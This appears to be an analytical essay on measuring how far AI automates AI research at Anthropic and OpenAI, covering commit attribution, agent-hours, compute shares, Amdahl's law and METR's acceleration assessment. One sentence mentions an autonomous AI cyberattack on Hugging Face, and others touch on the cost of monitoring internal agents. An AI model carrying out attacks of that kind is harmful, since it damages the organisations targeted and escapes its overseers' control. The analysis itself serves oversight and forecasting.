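A rating also depends on the list of tasks, and automation changes the tasks people do. *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* (Hochstein, 2026) traces this idea to cognitive systems engineering, a field that grew out of safety science in the early 1980s as computers took over critical systems. Its researchers found that automation gave operators different work, some of it entirely new, rather than simply less work.

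Wilmers and colleagues describe the same thing at Anthropic. Even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce. Instead, they have turned to "meta-work", such as building tools that show what the agents are doing and monitoring chains of agents. A list written before agents were common might not include any of this work.

Tasks can disappear too. Epoch AI gives the example of writing a memo to summarise findings, which AI systems may not need to do if they can share results in some other way. It also acknowledges that future systems may make progress in ways that look nothing like human research, and a task list based on human work would then leave out the work that mattered.

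Suppose a task list covers 100 hours of a team's work, and AI comes to lead 50 of them. People also start spending 25 hours monitoring agents, which isn't on the list. AI leads 50% of the work on the old list and 40% on one updated to include monitoring. If the team then drops 10 hours of memo-writing that people used to do, the updated share rises to 43%, although AI hasn't taken over any more work.

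Statistical agencies have a similar problem with consumer prices, because shops keep replacing old products with new ones. One solution is to compare each pair of consecutive months using only the products sold in both, and link the comparisons into a series. An automation index could do the same with tasks. It would be wise to also publish the share for the original list of tasks, since a widening gap between that share and the linked index would show how quickly the work was changing.

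A reader's comment on Redwood Research's blog, written before Anthropic published its index, goes further and calls the "fraction of work done by AIs" a "relatively useless" measure because having AI changes what work a company does. This is a strong objection to converting the share into a productivity gain, because the share also counts work that nobody would have bothered with before. But the share still shows who does the work, and a company where people lead almost none of it is in a very different position from one where they lead most of it, even if both progress at the same speed.

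### Criticism from outside and other measures

Ben Horowitz, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, is sceptical for a different reason. He said in October that a cycle of models building better successors would require lower computing needs, faster training, stronger capabilities and continued gains in later generations, and that "zero of those four have been met". EconoTimes replies that his conditions set a higher threshold than the one Anthropic was measuring. That seems right, because Claude could lead a quarter of Anthropic's research even if each new model needed more computing power than the last. The index is therefore not evidence for or against his argument.

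EconoTimes also points out that the index doesn't compare AI's performance with that of human researchers. A team may let AI lead a task because it is cheaper or available at any hour, even if a good engineer would do the task better. A rise in the share led by AI is therefore stronger evidence that people are willing to hand over work than that AI does the work well. Still, companies that handed over too much would presumably notice when their experiments failed.

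Chan, Padarath and colleagues propose measures that need neither a list of tasks nor a rater. One is the share of AI R&D spending that goes to capital rather than staff. If AI replaces researchers, spending should shift from salaries to computing. But the share would also rise without any automation if companies trained larger models.

Another is how researchers divide their time, which would be a useful check on the ratings because people can report what they did last week without judging how autonomous an agent was. The index would be much easier to believe if researchers spent fewer hours writing code and more choosing problems and checking agents as the share of work led by AI rose. If they kept spending just as many hours writing code, there would be reason to doubt the ratings.

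## Counting code, agent time and computing power

Codebase history, agent running time and computing bills offer another check on a company's automation ratings. Work produces these records anyway, whether or not anyone admits to using AI, and they don't depend on a rater choosing between Level 3 and Level 4. But the amount of code, agent time or computing can grow without AI taking over any more of the research.

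### Who wrote the merged code

Programmers already keep a full history of their code, in which every saved change, or commit, has a date, an author and a list of the changed lines. When a team approves a change, it merges the commit into the shared codebase. To calculate AI's share of merged code, a company has to match the lines an agent wrote during a session with the lines that later reach the codebase. That gets harder if a person rewrites half of what the agent drafted. Chan and colleagues point to a standard that Cursor, a maker of coding tools, has proposed for labelling AI-written code.

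Anthropic's figure of more than 80% for May 2026 covers lines merged to production. The company's leaders have publicly estimated 90% or more, but they also count scripts and experimental code. Anthropic considers the lower figure conservative because its attribution system has gaps and because the lines it doesn't attribute to Claude include auto-generated code that no person typed.

This share and the eightfold rise in code per engineer since 2024 suggest that people type well under 20% of the code. If Claude wrote 80% of it, the remaining 20% would be 1.6 times as much code as an engineer merged in 2024. Engineers probably don't type 60% more now than they did before they had agents. If they type no more than before, Claude's code and auto-generated code make up at least 87.5% of the total.

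The eightfold rise is less reliable than the share. Anthropic gives the baseline as 2024 in one place and as 2021 to 2025 in another, although output had already begun to climb in 2025. Longer code inflates both figures. If AI uses two lines wherever a person would use one, 80 lines of AI code do the work of 40. With 20 lines written by people, AI's share of the useful code is then 40 out of 60, or 67%.

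Both figures also include work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April, Claude shipped more than 800 fixes for one class of software errors, and the engineer overseeing it estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. The fixes may have been valuable, but they raised AI's share of the code without replacing any work that engineers had been doing.

Epoch AI tried to avoid the problem of wordy code by estimating time instead of counting lines. It used the public codebase of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Three AI models estimated how long an experienced engineer without AI would need for each merged pull request, a set of changes that a programmer submits for approval. Epoch AI then added up the hours for each of 41 core contributors on each day they worked. In the third quarter of 2025, about 3 of 422 of these days included at least 24 hours of estimated work, more than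 anyone could do unaided. In the second quarter of 2026, about 69 of 844 did, or 8%.

Epoch AI treats these hours as an upper bound on the time saved, because without AI the engineers would have built less or built it differently. The three models ranked the pull requests similarly by size but gave different hours. For the median pull request, the highest estimate was 2.5 times the lowest, so the rise in hours is more believable than the number of hours. Codex is a product, so the trend may differ for the code that OpenAI uses to train its models.

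### AI labels on public code

Outsiders can't see Anthropic's codebase, but they can read millions of commits on GitHub, the website where most open-source projects keep their code. Many coding agents can be identified from their commits, either because they commit from their own account or because they add a line naming the AI as co-author to the message that describes the change.

By this measure, Claude Code's share of all public commits rose from 0.7% in late September 2025 to 4.5% in mid-March 2026, according to AI Focus' *damn claude, that's a lot of commits* (2026). Total public commits more than doubled over the same period, from 27.7 million a week to 57.8 million. Claude Code's labelled commits account for only 2.4 million of the extra 30 million. Much of the rest is probably unlabelled AI work, since people are unlikely to have doubled their own output in six months.

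The share of commits with AI labels depends heavily on which projects are counted. For the first half of 2026, Stephen O'Grady of the analyst firm RedMonk found AI labels on fewer than 1% of commits to 15 large projects. *A year of AI disclosure in critical packages* (2026) extended the count to 5,682 repositories (project codebases) behind widely used software packages and found labels on 4.1% of commits. Looking for more kinds of label added about half a percentage point, so most of the difference came from the choice of projects. Even in the larger set, ten repositories accounted for 41% of the year's labelled commits.

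The result also depends on whether a study counts pull requests or whole projects. Amplifying (2026), which publishes a daily index of coding agents, sampled 1,990 recent pull requests around 1 December and found a sign of an agent on 17.8%. Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Very Much! Adoption of Coding Agent in New GitHub Projects*, found traces of agents in 72% of projects started after August 2025, compared with 26% of older ones. A project counts if it has even one file of instructions for an agent, so the 72% measures use rather than AI's share of the work.

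| Unit | Period | Share with a sign of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Commits to 15 large projects | First half of 2026 | Under 1% |
| All public GitHub commits | Mid-March 2026 | 4.5% (Claude Code only) |
| Commits to widely used packages | July 2026 | 5.3% |
| Recent pull requests | About 1 December 2026 | 17.8% |
| New projects | September 2025 to April 2026 | 72% |

All these counts miss work that leaves no trace. Claude Code lets users replace its label with any text, and Cursor lets them switch its label off. Among the new projects that contained files for agents, 23% had no labelled commits.

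Searching for only one kind of label misses even more. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (Khosravani and Mockus, 2026) combined several methods and found 850,157 Claude Code commits in data up to autumn 2025. Searching for Claude's own account, as most studies of adoption do, would have found 3.3% of them. Codex had more pull requests than any other agent but hardly appears in commit records. Counting only commits therefore misses nearly all the projects that use Codex, while counting only pull requests misses 79% of the projects with Claude Code commits.

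Software for detecting unlabelled AI commits isn't accurate enough to make up for the missing labels. In *Agent or Human?*, Horikawa, Li and colleagues (2026) removed the labels from commits in 1,226 repositories and trained detectors on what was left. Message length was one of the best clues, since a typical Claude Code message had 73 words, compared with 10 for a human one. But only about 6% of the commits had carried an agent's label, and at that rate two-thirds of the commits flagged by the best detector had never had one. Some of these may have been unlabelled AI work, which would make the detector more accurate than this suggests, but it's impossible to tell from the commits alone.

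Counting changed lines instead of commits lowers agents' share slightly, to 5.5% in the same data. The median Claude Code commit changed 60 lines, compared with 21 for the median human commit, and *Agentic Much?* (2026), also by Robbes and colleagues, likewise found that AI-assisted commits are larger. Agents' share of lines is still low because a small number of very large human commits, probably including imported or generated files, dominate the total.

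Labels crediting AI can also become more common without any more AI use, so a count of them can be mistaken for a rise in automation. Microsoft's code editor, VS Code, can name GitHub Copilot, an AI coding tool, as a co-author. In April 2026, Microsoft changed the default for this setting from off to its broadest option without telling users, according to It's FOSS. TechRadar reports that Copilot's name then appeared on commits whose authors hadn't used it, and that Microsoft reversed the change.

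Switching tools has a similar effect. In the widely used packages, commits naming Claude Code as co-author rose from 97 in December 2025 to 2,037 in March 2026, soon after Anthropic released two new models. Some of the developers who made these commits may previously have used an AI tool that left no label. Commit size also matters. Replit, a coding platform, makes a commit after every prompt, so a longer conversation produces more AI commits even if the resulting program is the same.

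### What OpenAI reported in September 2026

OpenAI measured how long its agents run, including agents running side by side and subagents that other agents start. By mid-August 2026, its research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. At eight hours per workday, that is 24.8 hours of agent time per human workday, according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*. Before June, the agents' total had been smaller than the people's.

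Agent-hours measure how long agents run, not how much work they get done. If an agent could finish a job alone in three hours but instead splits it among four subagents that take two hours each, the count rises from three agent-hours to eight. A slower model would also log more hours for the same work.

OpenAI also reports that the median researcher, ranked by agent use, used more than $600 worth of tokens a day by mid-August, at the prices outside developers pay. The researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000 worth. The top tenth of researchers therefore used at least twice as much as the bottom half combined, so the average of 3.1 agent-workdays is a poor guide to a typical researcher's day.

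The programmer Simon Willison (2026) reads OpenAI's chart as showing that median spending rose from almost nothing in February to about $150 a day in June and about $600 a day in late August. He guesses that access to a new model caused the jump. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* reports that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents has recently been doubling roughly every month. At that rate, $600 a day would pass $2 million a day within a year, so the growth has to slow.

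Changes in price could produce some of this growth. If a new model costs twice as much per token, spending doubles for the same use. Cheaper tokens can also raise spending by encouraging waste. If the price halves and researchers let an agent attempt each task three times instead of once, spending rises by half, but the number of finished tasks may not change.

In August, the number of experiments per active experimenter reached its highest level since OpenAI began tracking it in January 2025. It rose along with Codex use, but OpenAI acknowledges that its computing supply also grew significantly. With more chips, researchers can run more experiments even if they write all the code themselves. The average would also rise if people who ran only a few experiments stopped running any.

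OpenAI also sorted its agents' tokens by Epoch AI's six phases of research. Writing research and infrastructure code was the largest category in January. Every category had grown by August, notably technical help and monitoring runs, but high-level planning remained a very small share of the tokens. This fits OpenAI's statement that people still set its research priorities. But token counts understate planning, because a decision between two experiments might take 200 words while the code for either takes thousands. Planning could therefore remain a small share even if agents made every decision.

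Some of the better evidence in the account is about human work that has disappeared. Researchers at OpenAI now post less often in one of the main internal channels for asking other teams for technical help. Attendance fell at several teams' office hours for troubleshooting experiments, and one team stopped holding them. OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel that has picked up the questions. More reliable infrastructure could also have reduced the need for help, but OpenAI's staff attribute the decline to the agents.

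OpenAI estimated how often agents succeed by having an AI classifier judge the outcomes of a random 2% of conversations from January to July. It grouped tasks by how long they would take a person. Success rates generally rose over the period, but more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks involved at least one human intervention.

Mink points out in *OpenAI’s research agents show how frontier labs could compound their advantage* that the charts exclude tasks with uncertain outcomes. Suppose agents succeed at 60 of 100 tasks, fail at 20 and leave 20 unclear. The published success rate would be 75%, but the true rate could be from 60% to 80%. Success rates can also rise because researchers write clearer instructions or stop giving agents the kinds of task they fail.

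Anthropic's success rates aren't comparable with OpenAI's. Anthropic reports that Claude succeeded in 76% of coding sessions on the most open-ended tasks in May, up 50 percentage points in six months. The judge, another copy of Claude, counts a session as a success only if the user didn't need to correct the agent. Under that rule, many of OpenAI's successful longer tasks might count as failures.

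OpenAI calls its measurements preliminary. They cover most but not all of its agent use, and "researcher" means anyone in the research organisation, including people who manage projects or build infrastructure. The company expects researchers to spend more of their time on the tasks that are hardest to automate, and doesn't expect research overall to speed up as much as these figures have risen.

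### Computing as a share of research spending

At $600 a working day, one researcher's agents would cost about $150,000 a year at list prices, enough to raise the capital share that Chan and colleagues propose tracking:

capital share = computing costs for R&D / all R&D costs, including staff

Suppose a company spends $60 million a year on computing for research and $40 million on research staff, with no other costs. Its capital share is 60%. The table shows how several changes would affect that share.

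| Change | Computing | Staff | Capital share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $60 million | $40 million | 60% |
| Agents replace a quarter of the staff at the same cost | $70 million | $30 million | 70% |
| The company buys more chips for experiments | $93 million | $40 million | 70% |
| Agents replace a quarter of the staff, and pay rises by a third for the rest | $70 million | $40 million | 64% |

Someone reading the accounts can't tell the second row from the third by the share alone, although only the second involves automation. A rise of about 56% in the price of computing would have the same effect as buying the extra chips. The last row has as much automation as the second, but higher pay hides more than half of the increase. Pay realistically could rise this way, because a researcher who directs many agents may become more valuable to the company until AI can do that job as well.

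A single larger model probably wouldn't change the share much. Epoch AI estimates that final training runs, which produce the finished model, account for only a small fraction of R&D computing costs. Growth in experiments is a more likely source of error.

Epoch AI has also collected spending figures for Anthropic and two Chinese AI companies, MiniMax and Z.ai. In 2025, Anthropic spent about $4.1 billion on computing for R&D and $2.9 billion on staff and other costs, excluding computing used to serve customers. That gives a rough capital share of 59%, compared with 51% for MiniMax in the first three quarters of the year and 60% for Z.ai in the first half. The true shares are higher, because staff and other costs cover the whole company, not just research. Anthropic's figures come from press reports of its projections.

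These numbers are weak evidence that Z.ai had automated its research slightly more than Anthropic had, because companies differ in what they pay for chips and engineers and in how much they spend on each. The capital share is more useful for tracking one company over several years, particularly if its headcount and computing prices are known.

### Computing for a company's own agents

A company can also track how it divides its computing power between training models, running experiments, serving customers and internal inference (running AI for its own staff). If agents take over more research, internal inference should grow faster than the other uses. Chan and colleagues suggest comparing internal inference with the computing power used to serve customers, to separate the effect of automation from that of company growth.

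Suppose a company has 100 units of computing power and uses 55 for training and experiments, 40 for customers and 5 for internal agents. A year later it has 200 units and uses 100, 70 and 30 for the same purposes. Internal agents' share of the total has risen from 5% to 15%, and their use has risen from one-eighth of customers' use to three-sevenths. Both figures would have stayed the same if every use had grown at the same rate, so the company is using agents more heavily.

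A change in customer use can distort the comparison, however. If customers' use had fallen from 40 units to 20 and the company had given the spare chips to training, internal agents would still have 5% of the total. But the ratio of their use to customers' use would have risen from one-eighth to a quarter, with no change in how the research was done. Publishing the full breakdown is safer than publishing either ratio.

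Safety measures can also shift computing use. Mink reports that monitoring AI systems adds roughly 20% to the inference computing it covers. If a company began monitoring all its internal agents, the 5 units would become 6 even though the agents did no more research. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI also paused some training in 2026 after an autonomous AI cyberattack on the company Hugging Face. When OpenAI restricted its Astra model in August, computing for one kind of Astra training fell by 59% in a week, but other models used about 85% of the freed computing. The split of computing between models changed sharply for reasons unrelated to automation.

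More efficient models can push the measure in the other direction. If each token needs half as much computing power and researchers use the same number of tokens, the computing power used for internal inference falls by half, even though agents do as much work as before. Publishing the number of tokens alongside the computing power would reveal this.

The biggest weakness may be that an agent's own computing is counted separately from the experiments it launches. In the invented paper on near-duplicate documents, the agent's tokens would count as internal inference, but the 40 training runs it launched would count as experimentation and would probably use far more computing power. An agent could therefore run all of a company's experiments while internal inference remained a small part of the total computing power used. A simple fix would be to label each experiment by whether a person or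 an agent launched it.

Outsiders can only estimate how developers divide their computing between research, training and inference. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) presents such estimates for five leading developers. In *Our estimates of how much computing power is used*, Epoch AI gives 90% confidence intervals and acknowledges some guesswork. An estimate of total inference is also of limited use here, because it combines the tokens a company sells to customers with those its own researchers use.

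## From AI's share of the work to the speed of progress

Even a complete account of a company's chips, agents and automated tasks wouldn't show how fast its models were improving. AI could do most of the work and still speed up research only a little if the tasks left to people take up most of the time or if experiments have to wait for chips. Forecasters usually get from AI's share of the work to a rate of progress by estimating uplift and then allowing for computing power. In autumn 2026, METR instead measured acceleration at Anthropic directly.

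### Amdahl's law applied to research

Amdahl's law gives the speed-up of a whole job when only part of it gets faster:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

Here *f* is the fraction of the original time spent on the tasks AI affects, and *s* is how many times as fast those tasks become. Suppose a project takes 100 hours without AI, and AI makes 80% of the work eight times as fast. That part shrinks from 80 hours to 10 and the other 20 hours don't change, so the project takes 30 hours and goes about 3.3 times as fast. If AI affects only half of the work, the other 50 hours remain however good the AI is, so the project can't go more than twice as fast.

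| Share of the work affected | Tasks go 3 times as fast | Tasks go 8 times as fast | Tasks take no time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.5 | 1.8 | 2 |
| 80% | 2.1 | 3.3 | 5 |
| 95% | 2.7 | 5.9 | 20 |
| 99% | 2.9 | 7.5 | 100 |

If AI makes tasks only three times as fast, raising its share of the work from 80% to 99% has a modest effect on the overall speed of research, but if AI finishes its tasks almost instantly, the last few per cent add more speed than all the earlier increases combined. Two forecasters who agree on AI's current share can therefore expect very different speedups from the next increase.

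The formula leaves out the time people spend instructing agents and checking what they produce. If that took 10 hours in the first example, the project would take 40 hours instead of 30, and the speed-up would fall from 3.3 to 2.5.

Amdahl's law also shows why Anthropic's headline figure, the 26% of research work that AI led in August 2026, is a poor guide to speed. If AI sped up only that work, research could go at most 1 / 0.74, or 1.35, times as fast. But AI also does large parts of the work that people direct closely. Suppose the index's weights are the hours the work would take without AI, with 26% at Level 4, 65% at Level 3 and 9% at lower levels, and that AI makes the Level 4 tasks ten times as fast, the Level 3 tasks three times as fast and the rest no faster. A hundred hours of work would then take 33, a threefold speed-up. Finishing the Level 4 tasks instantly would raise the speed-up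 only to 3.3, while making the Level 3 tasks six times as fast would raise it to 4.5. These task speed-ups are invented, but with anything like these proportions, most of the time still to be saved is in work that AI doesn't lead.

### When people change what they do

Amdahl's law assumes that every project needs the same mix of tasks as before. That is reasonable for a computer program, but researchers tend to ask for more code when it takes less effort to produce.

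If a researcher spends half the day coding and AI makes coding eight times as fast, the overall speed-up is 1.8 with a fixed mix of tasks. Kwa's figure of 2.8 assumes that the researcher still spends half the day coding, and so produces more code without doing more of anything else. This figure is above the limit of 2 in Amdahl's law because the extra code has some value on its own.

The code figures give some reason to prefer Kwa's version. If every project needed a fixed amount of code and coding had taken half the time, engineers could at most have doubled the number of projects, and therefore their output of code. Anthropic's engineers merged eight times as much code, and the extra was either useful or mostly padding.

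Kwa leans towards the first explanation, and all his models give an uplift from coding agents above 2 if new code is as good and as concise as old code. Others at METR disagree. Nate Rush, for example, replied that if AI-written code is 1.5 times as long and about half of what remains is nearly worthless, the real increase is closer to 2.5-fold. With that figure, Kwa's formula gives an uplift of about 1.6. Comparing samples of old and new code, after removing everything that doesn't affect what the programs do, would settle much of this dispute, but only Anthropic has the code.

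### The limit set by computing power

Researchers who work faster also want to run more experiments, and a company can't add chips at the same rate. Greenblatt, at Redwood Research, represents this with a formula in which labour and computing power can partly replace each other:

speed-up of research = (speed-up of labour)^0.55 × (growth in computing power)^0.45

If staff work four times as fast with the same chips, research goes 4^0.55 ≈ 2.1 times as fast. The third of AI progress that Greenblatt attributes to larger training runs doesn't speed up, so overall progress goes 2/3 × 2.1 + 1/3 ≈ 1.75 times as fast.

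The exponents are guesses. Greenblatt finds anything from 0.3 to 0.7 for labour "somewhat plausible", and the choice matters a great deal.

| Exponent on labour | Overall progress if staff work 4 times as fast | Labour speed-up needed to double overall progress |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.3 times | 21 times |
| 0.55 | 1.8 times | 5.3 times |
| 0.7 | 2.1 times | 3.7 times |

Anthropic estimated in spring 2026 that doubling its overall progress would take an uplift about ten times larger than the one it observed. Its staff had reported roughly fourfold output, so the required uplift would be about fortyfold. Greenblatt is very sceptical of this estimate. His formula supports him even with the exponent least favourable to labour, since a fortyfold speed-up would then make progress 2.4 times as fast. He trusts the formula only up to about thirtyfold, but fortyfold isn't far beyond that. Anthropic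 may have meant only that its staff would have to report a fortyfold uplift in the survey before the company believed progress had doubled.

### Trials with and without AI

All these calculations depend on a good estimate of uplift. METR's two trials show why randomised trials, which should be the best way to estimate uplift, no longer work well.

In the first study, which ran from February to June 2025, experienced open-source developers listed tasks they planned to do, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. This result is out of date as a measure of AI, since the tools of early 2025 were far weaker than today's. But the developers also mistakenly believed that AI had sped them up, which is still relevant because so much of the evidence on uplift consists of people's impressions of their own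 speed.

METR (2026) describes the second trial, which began in August 2025 and covered 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The ten developers who had also taken part in the first trial finished tasks in 18% less time with AI, which means they worked 1.22 times as fast. The 47 new recruits took 4% less time, working 1.04 times as fast. Both confidence intervals include zero effect.

METR believes these results are probably too low, because developers had become unwilling to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided any task that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would otherwise take 20. Another completed none of the tasks on which METR had prohibited AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which made it easier to decline.

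This kind of selection can hide most of the effect. Suppose a developer has 100 tasks that each take an hour by hand, and AI would save 10% of the time on 70 of them and 80% on the other 30. AI would save 31 hours in total, making the developer about 1.4 times as fast. If the developer keeps those 30 tasks out of the trial, it will show a saving of only 10%, or 1.1 times as fast. As AI gets better, people will withhold more tasks, and a trial like this will detect less of the effect.

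Running agents in parallel causes a separate problem, because a developer who works on something else while an agent runs can't easily say how long either task took. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that newer models speed developers up materially, but that the method can't reliably measure by how much.

METR is considering shorter and better-paid experiments, or giving everyone the same fixed tasks. Fixed tasks would stop developers from withholding the tasks AI does best. They would also exclude the extra work people take on because AI makes it quick, so they would measure the speed-up in Amdahl's formula rather than the one in Kwa's. None of these designs covers the parts of AI research that aren't coding.

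### What staff say about their own output

Without reliable trials, forecasters use surveys. In METR's survey of technical workers, respondents estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable in March 2026, and they forecast 2.5 times for March 2027. March 2025 was in the middle of the trial in which METR measured a slowdown. This is a reason to treat the later figures with caution too, although the two results don't contradict each other, since the groups were different people and value isn't the same as speed.

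Greenblatt complains that Anthropic didn't specify what its fourfold figure means. It could mean that AI is as useful as having all staff do everything, including thinking and meetings, four times as fast. It could mean that AI is as useful as having four times as many staff, which is much less useful because a larger team has to coordinate and many steps can't start until others finish. Or it could mean only that the work staff did last week, including tasks nobody would have done by hand, would have taken four times as long without AI.

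The difference greatly affects forecasts. Greenblatt wrote that if he came to believe the first meaning, his median estimate of when AI will fully automate coding would move from four years away to about 1.3 years away. He didn't believe it, and guessed that well-informed employees would put the true figure closer to 1.5 than to 4.

METR has been equally critical of such polls. In its review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR (2026) objected to the staff survey's sample size, its coarse questions and how they were framed. By October, estimates in informal polls on the company's internal chat went as high as 12 times, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026). METR gave them little weight because staff had answered without much thought. The estimates suggest that people inside the company felt a large change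 during 2026, but a feeling of speed also misled the developers in the first trial.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

In an assessment published on 5 November 2026, METR asked whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before, and then how much of the change was due to AI, instead of adding up the effects of AI on staff.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. They did not try the unreleased models, and had not asked to, as Brinsa (2026) notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*.

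METR took no money for the work. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR depends on donations, although AI companies give it access to their models and let it use them for free. METR disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without that conflict had reviewed this person's work.

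The main public measurement of the speed of progress uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results on many benchmarks into one score. METR found that the scores of successive models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). At that pace, Anthropic makes about as much progress in one year as it previously made in two.

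A single jump can make the line steeper without a lasting change of pace. Suppose an index normally rises 10 points a year, and one unusually good model adds 9 points at once. The index rises 19 points that year, which looks like a 1.9-fold acceleration even if progress before and after the jump was no faster than usual. Mowshowitz accepts that someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could have explained Mythos Preview this way. The scores of later, unreleased models are evidence against that explanation because they continue the steeper climb. Including them raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9.

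Other choices in the analysis give values from 1.1 (almost no acceleration) to 2.9. The most important alternative includes models from all developers and gives 1.4 rather than 1.9. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, which could exaggerate the later change, or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. Anthropic may also really have sped up more than the rest of the field. Whatever the explanation, forecasters shouldn't apply Anthropic's 1.9 to AI as a whole.

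METR bases its overall judgement on more than AECI. It thinks Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. Many forecasters had expected less. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up by a factor of 1.15 to 1.3 for the year.

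### How much of the acceleration was due to AI

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, but acknowledges that this is uncertain. It had no decisive evidence, and Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's role.

Part of the argument depends on ruling out other explanations for the acceleration. METR is confident that the most obvious one, faster growth in training compute, wasn't the cause. But ordinary research advances could still be a cause, and METR thinks factors other than AI probably contributed in late 2025. Epoch AI found an earlier acceleration in several measures of AI capability that seems to date from the first reasoning models in 2024, so a new training method can evidently speed up progress without AI doing more of the research.

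METR also reports that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, though researchers described "signs of life". If METR is right about both points, AI has already had a large effect while mostly working under people's direction.

The 80% applies only to the extra progress. If models improve twice as fast as before, half of today's progress would have happened at the old pace, and AI accounts for 80% of the other half. AI alone would have raised the pace by a factor of 1.8. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, put this factor at 1.7, close to the result of applying the 80% to the logarithm of the speed-up. The choice between these methods matters much less than the uncertainty in the total speed-up. With the same 80%, AI's factor would be about 1.2 if overall progress had sped up by a factor of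 1.3, and 2.6 if it had sped up by a factor of 3.

### What Anthropic redacted

Readers can't check most of this reasoning. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and METR writes that the company redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic explained that the material could help other developers move faster. The redacted evidence includes key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

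The redactions most affect the 80% estimate of the part played by AI. The 1.9 estimate at least comes with an interval and a list of alternative results, while for the 80% the public has only the number and METR's statement that it had reasons for it. Forecasters most need to see the reasoning behind this figure because it would connect acceleration to automation.

Mowshowitz infers that METR's full case is stronger than the published one, which may be true, since METR saw much more than it could publish. But METR also writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to combine it. The redacted evidence may have persuaded METR but might not persuade everyone.

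Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between safety and capabilities. It did so partway through, before METR had reached any conclusion on it.

Anthropic's public statements had already been less informative than its private ones. In August it told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly but had not yet doubled the pace. Brinsa writes that the unpublished version, which METR was allowed to read, had a central estimate just below a 2x speedup and described exceeding 2x as plausible. METR used figures in that version to calculate that one indicator implied 1.97x. With this much uncertainty, 1.97x and 2x are practically the same.

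A factor of 2 matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, if AI is plausibly the cause. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) says it is plausible that Anthropic had already crossed an early-warning threshold with its July models.

### What a doubling implies about uplift

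If AI has roughly doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up the researchers by more than that. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) works backwards from METR's figure to calculate how much. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment and hasn't seen the unredacted version.

Cotra starts with the part of progress that comes from larger training runs, which researchers' speed doesn't affect. If that part is a third, better methods have to arrive 2.5 times as fast for overall progress to double. If it is half, they have to arrive three times as fast. Cotra allows for a range of 2 to 3 times. She then assumes that labour and computing power matter about equally in finding better methods, so labour has to speed up by the square of that factor, or 4 to 9 times.

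Even that would only be enough at the start. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, and the human workforce isn't growing any faster, so AI has to give people more and more help to keep up the new pace. Cotra thinks the uplift needed may be about 10 after several months of this. She stresses that the figure is very uncertain, but notes that it is close to the 12 that Anthropic's staff reported.

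That agreement is weak evidence. METR gave the polls little weight, and Cotra's figure assumes that AI caused the whole doubling. If AI contributed a factor of 1.7, as Lifland and colleagues estimate, the uplift required by Greenblatt's formula is only 3.7, ignoring that ideas are getting harder to find. The same assessment can therefore support an uplift anywhere from about 4 to 10, depending on the model used to interpret it.

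### Comparing the acceleration with AI's share of the work

An uplift of 3.7 fits Anthropic's automation ratings fairly well. AI would have to make Level 3 tasks about four times as fast to produce that uplift in the earlier example, where 26% of the work is at Level 4 and 65% is at Level 3. That is a large speedup for work that people still direct closely, but it is conceivable.

An uplift of 10 is much harder to reconcile with the ratings. It would mean doing 100 hours of work in 10, and the 9% of work below Level 3 would take 9 of those hours, leaving one for everything else. People could hardly direct two-thirds of a company's research in less than an hour. For Cotra's figure to be right, AI would have to speed up even the tasks where it only assists, or people would have to get a great deal of value from work they wouldn't have done before, as in Kwa's model. The ratings may also have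 risen between August and October.

The timing fits less well. AECI began to rise faster in October 2025, but AI led only about 1% of Anthropic's research as late as March 2026. Models also take months to develop, so those released in early 2026 came mostly from research done when AI led almost none of it. The share that AI leads can't explain the first months of the acceleration. Level 3 work or the non-AI factors that METR suspects might explain them.

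AI's effect may instead have arrived mostly after the spring. One of the forecasts by Lifland and colleagues assumes that AI had sped up progress by a factor of 1.2 in May and 1.7 in November. In Greenblatt's formula, a factor of 1.2 corresponds to an uplift of 1.6, almost exactly his guess that spring. If so, uplift more than doubled in half a year, while the share of work led by AI rose from almost nothing to a quarter. This account relies on a guess for each of the two dates.

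METR's assessment adds evidence about the models that the research produced, which AI's share of the work can't provide. A company could hand every task to AI and get high automation ratings even if its models got worse. The 1.9 figure makes that unlikely at Anthropic.

### Progress on tasks that are easy to check

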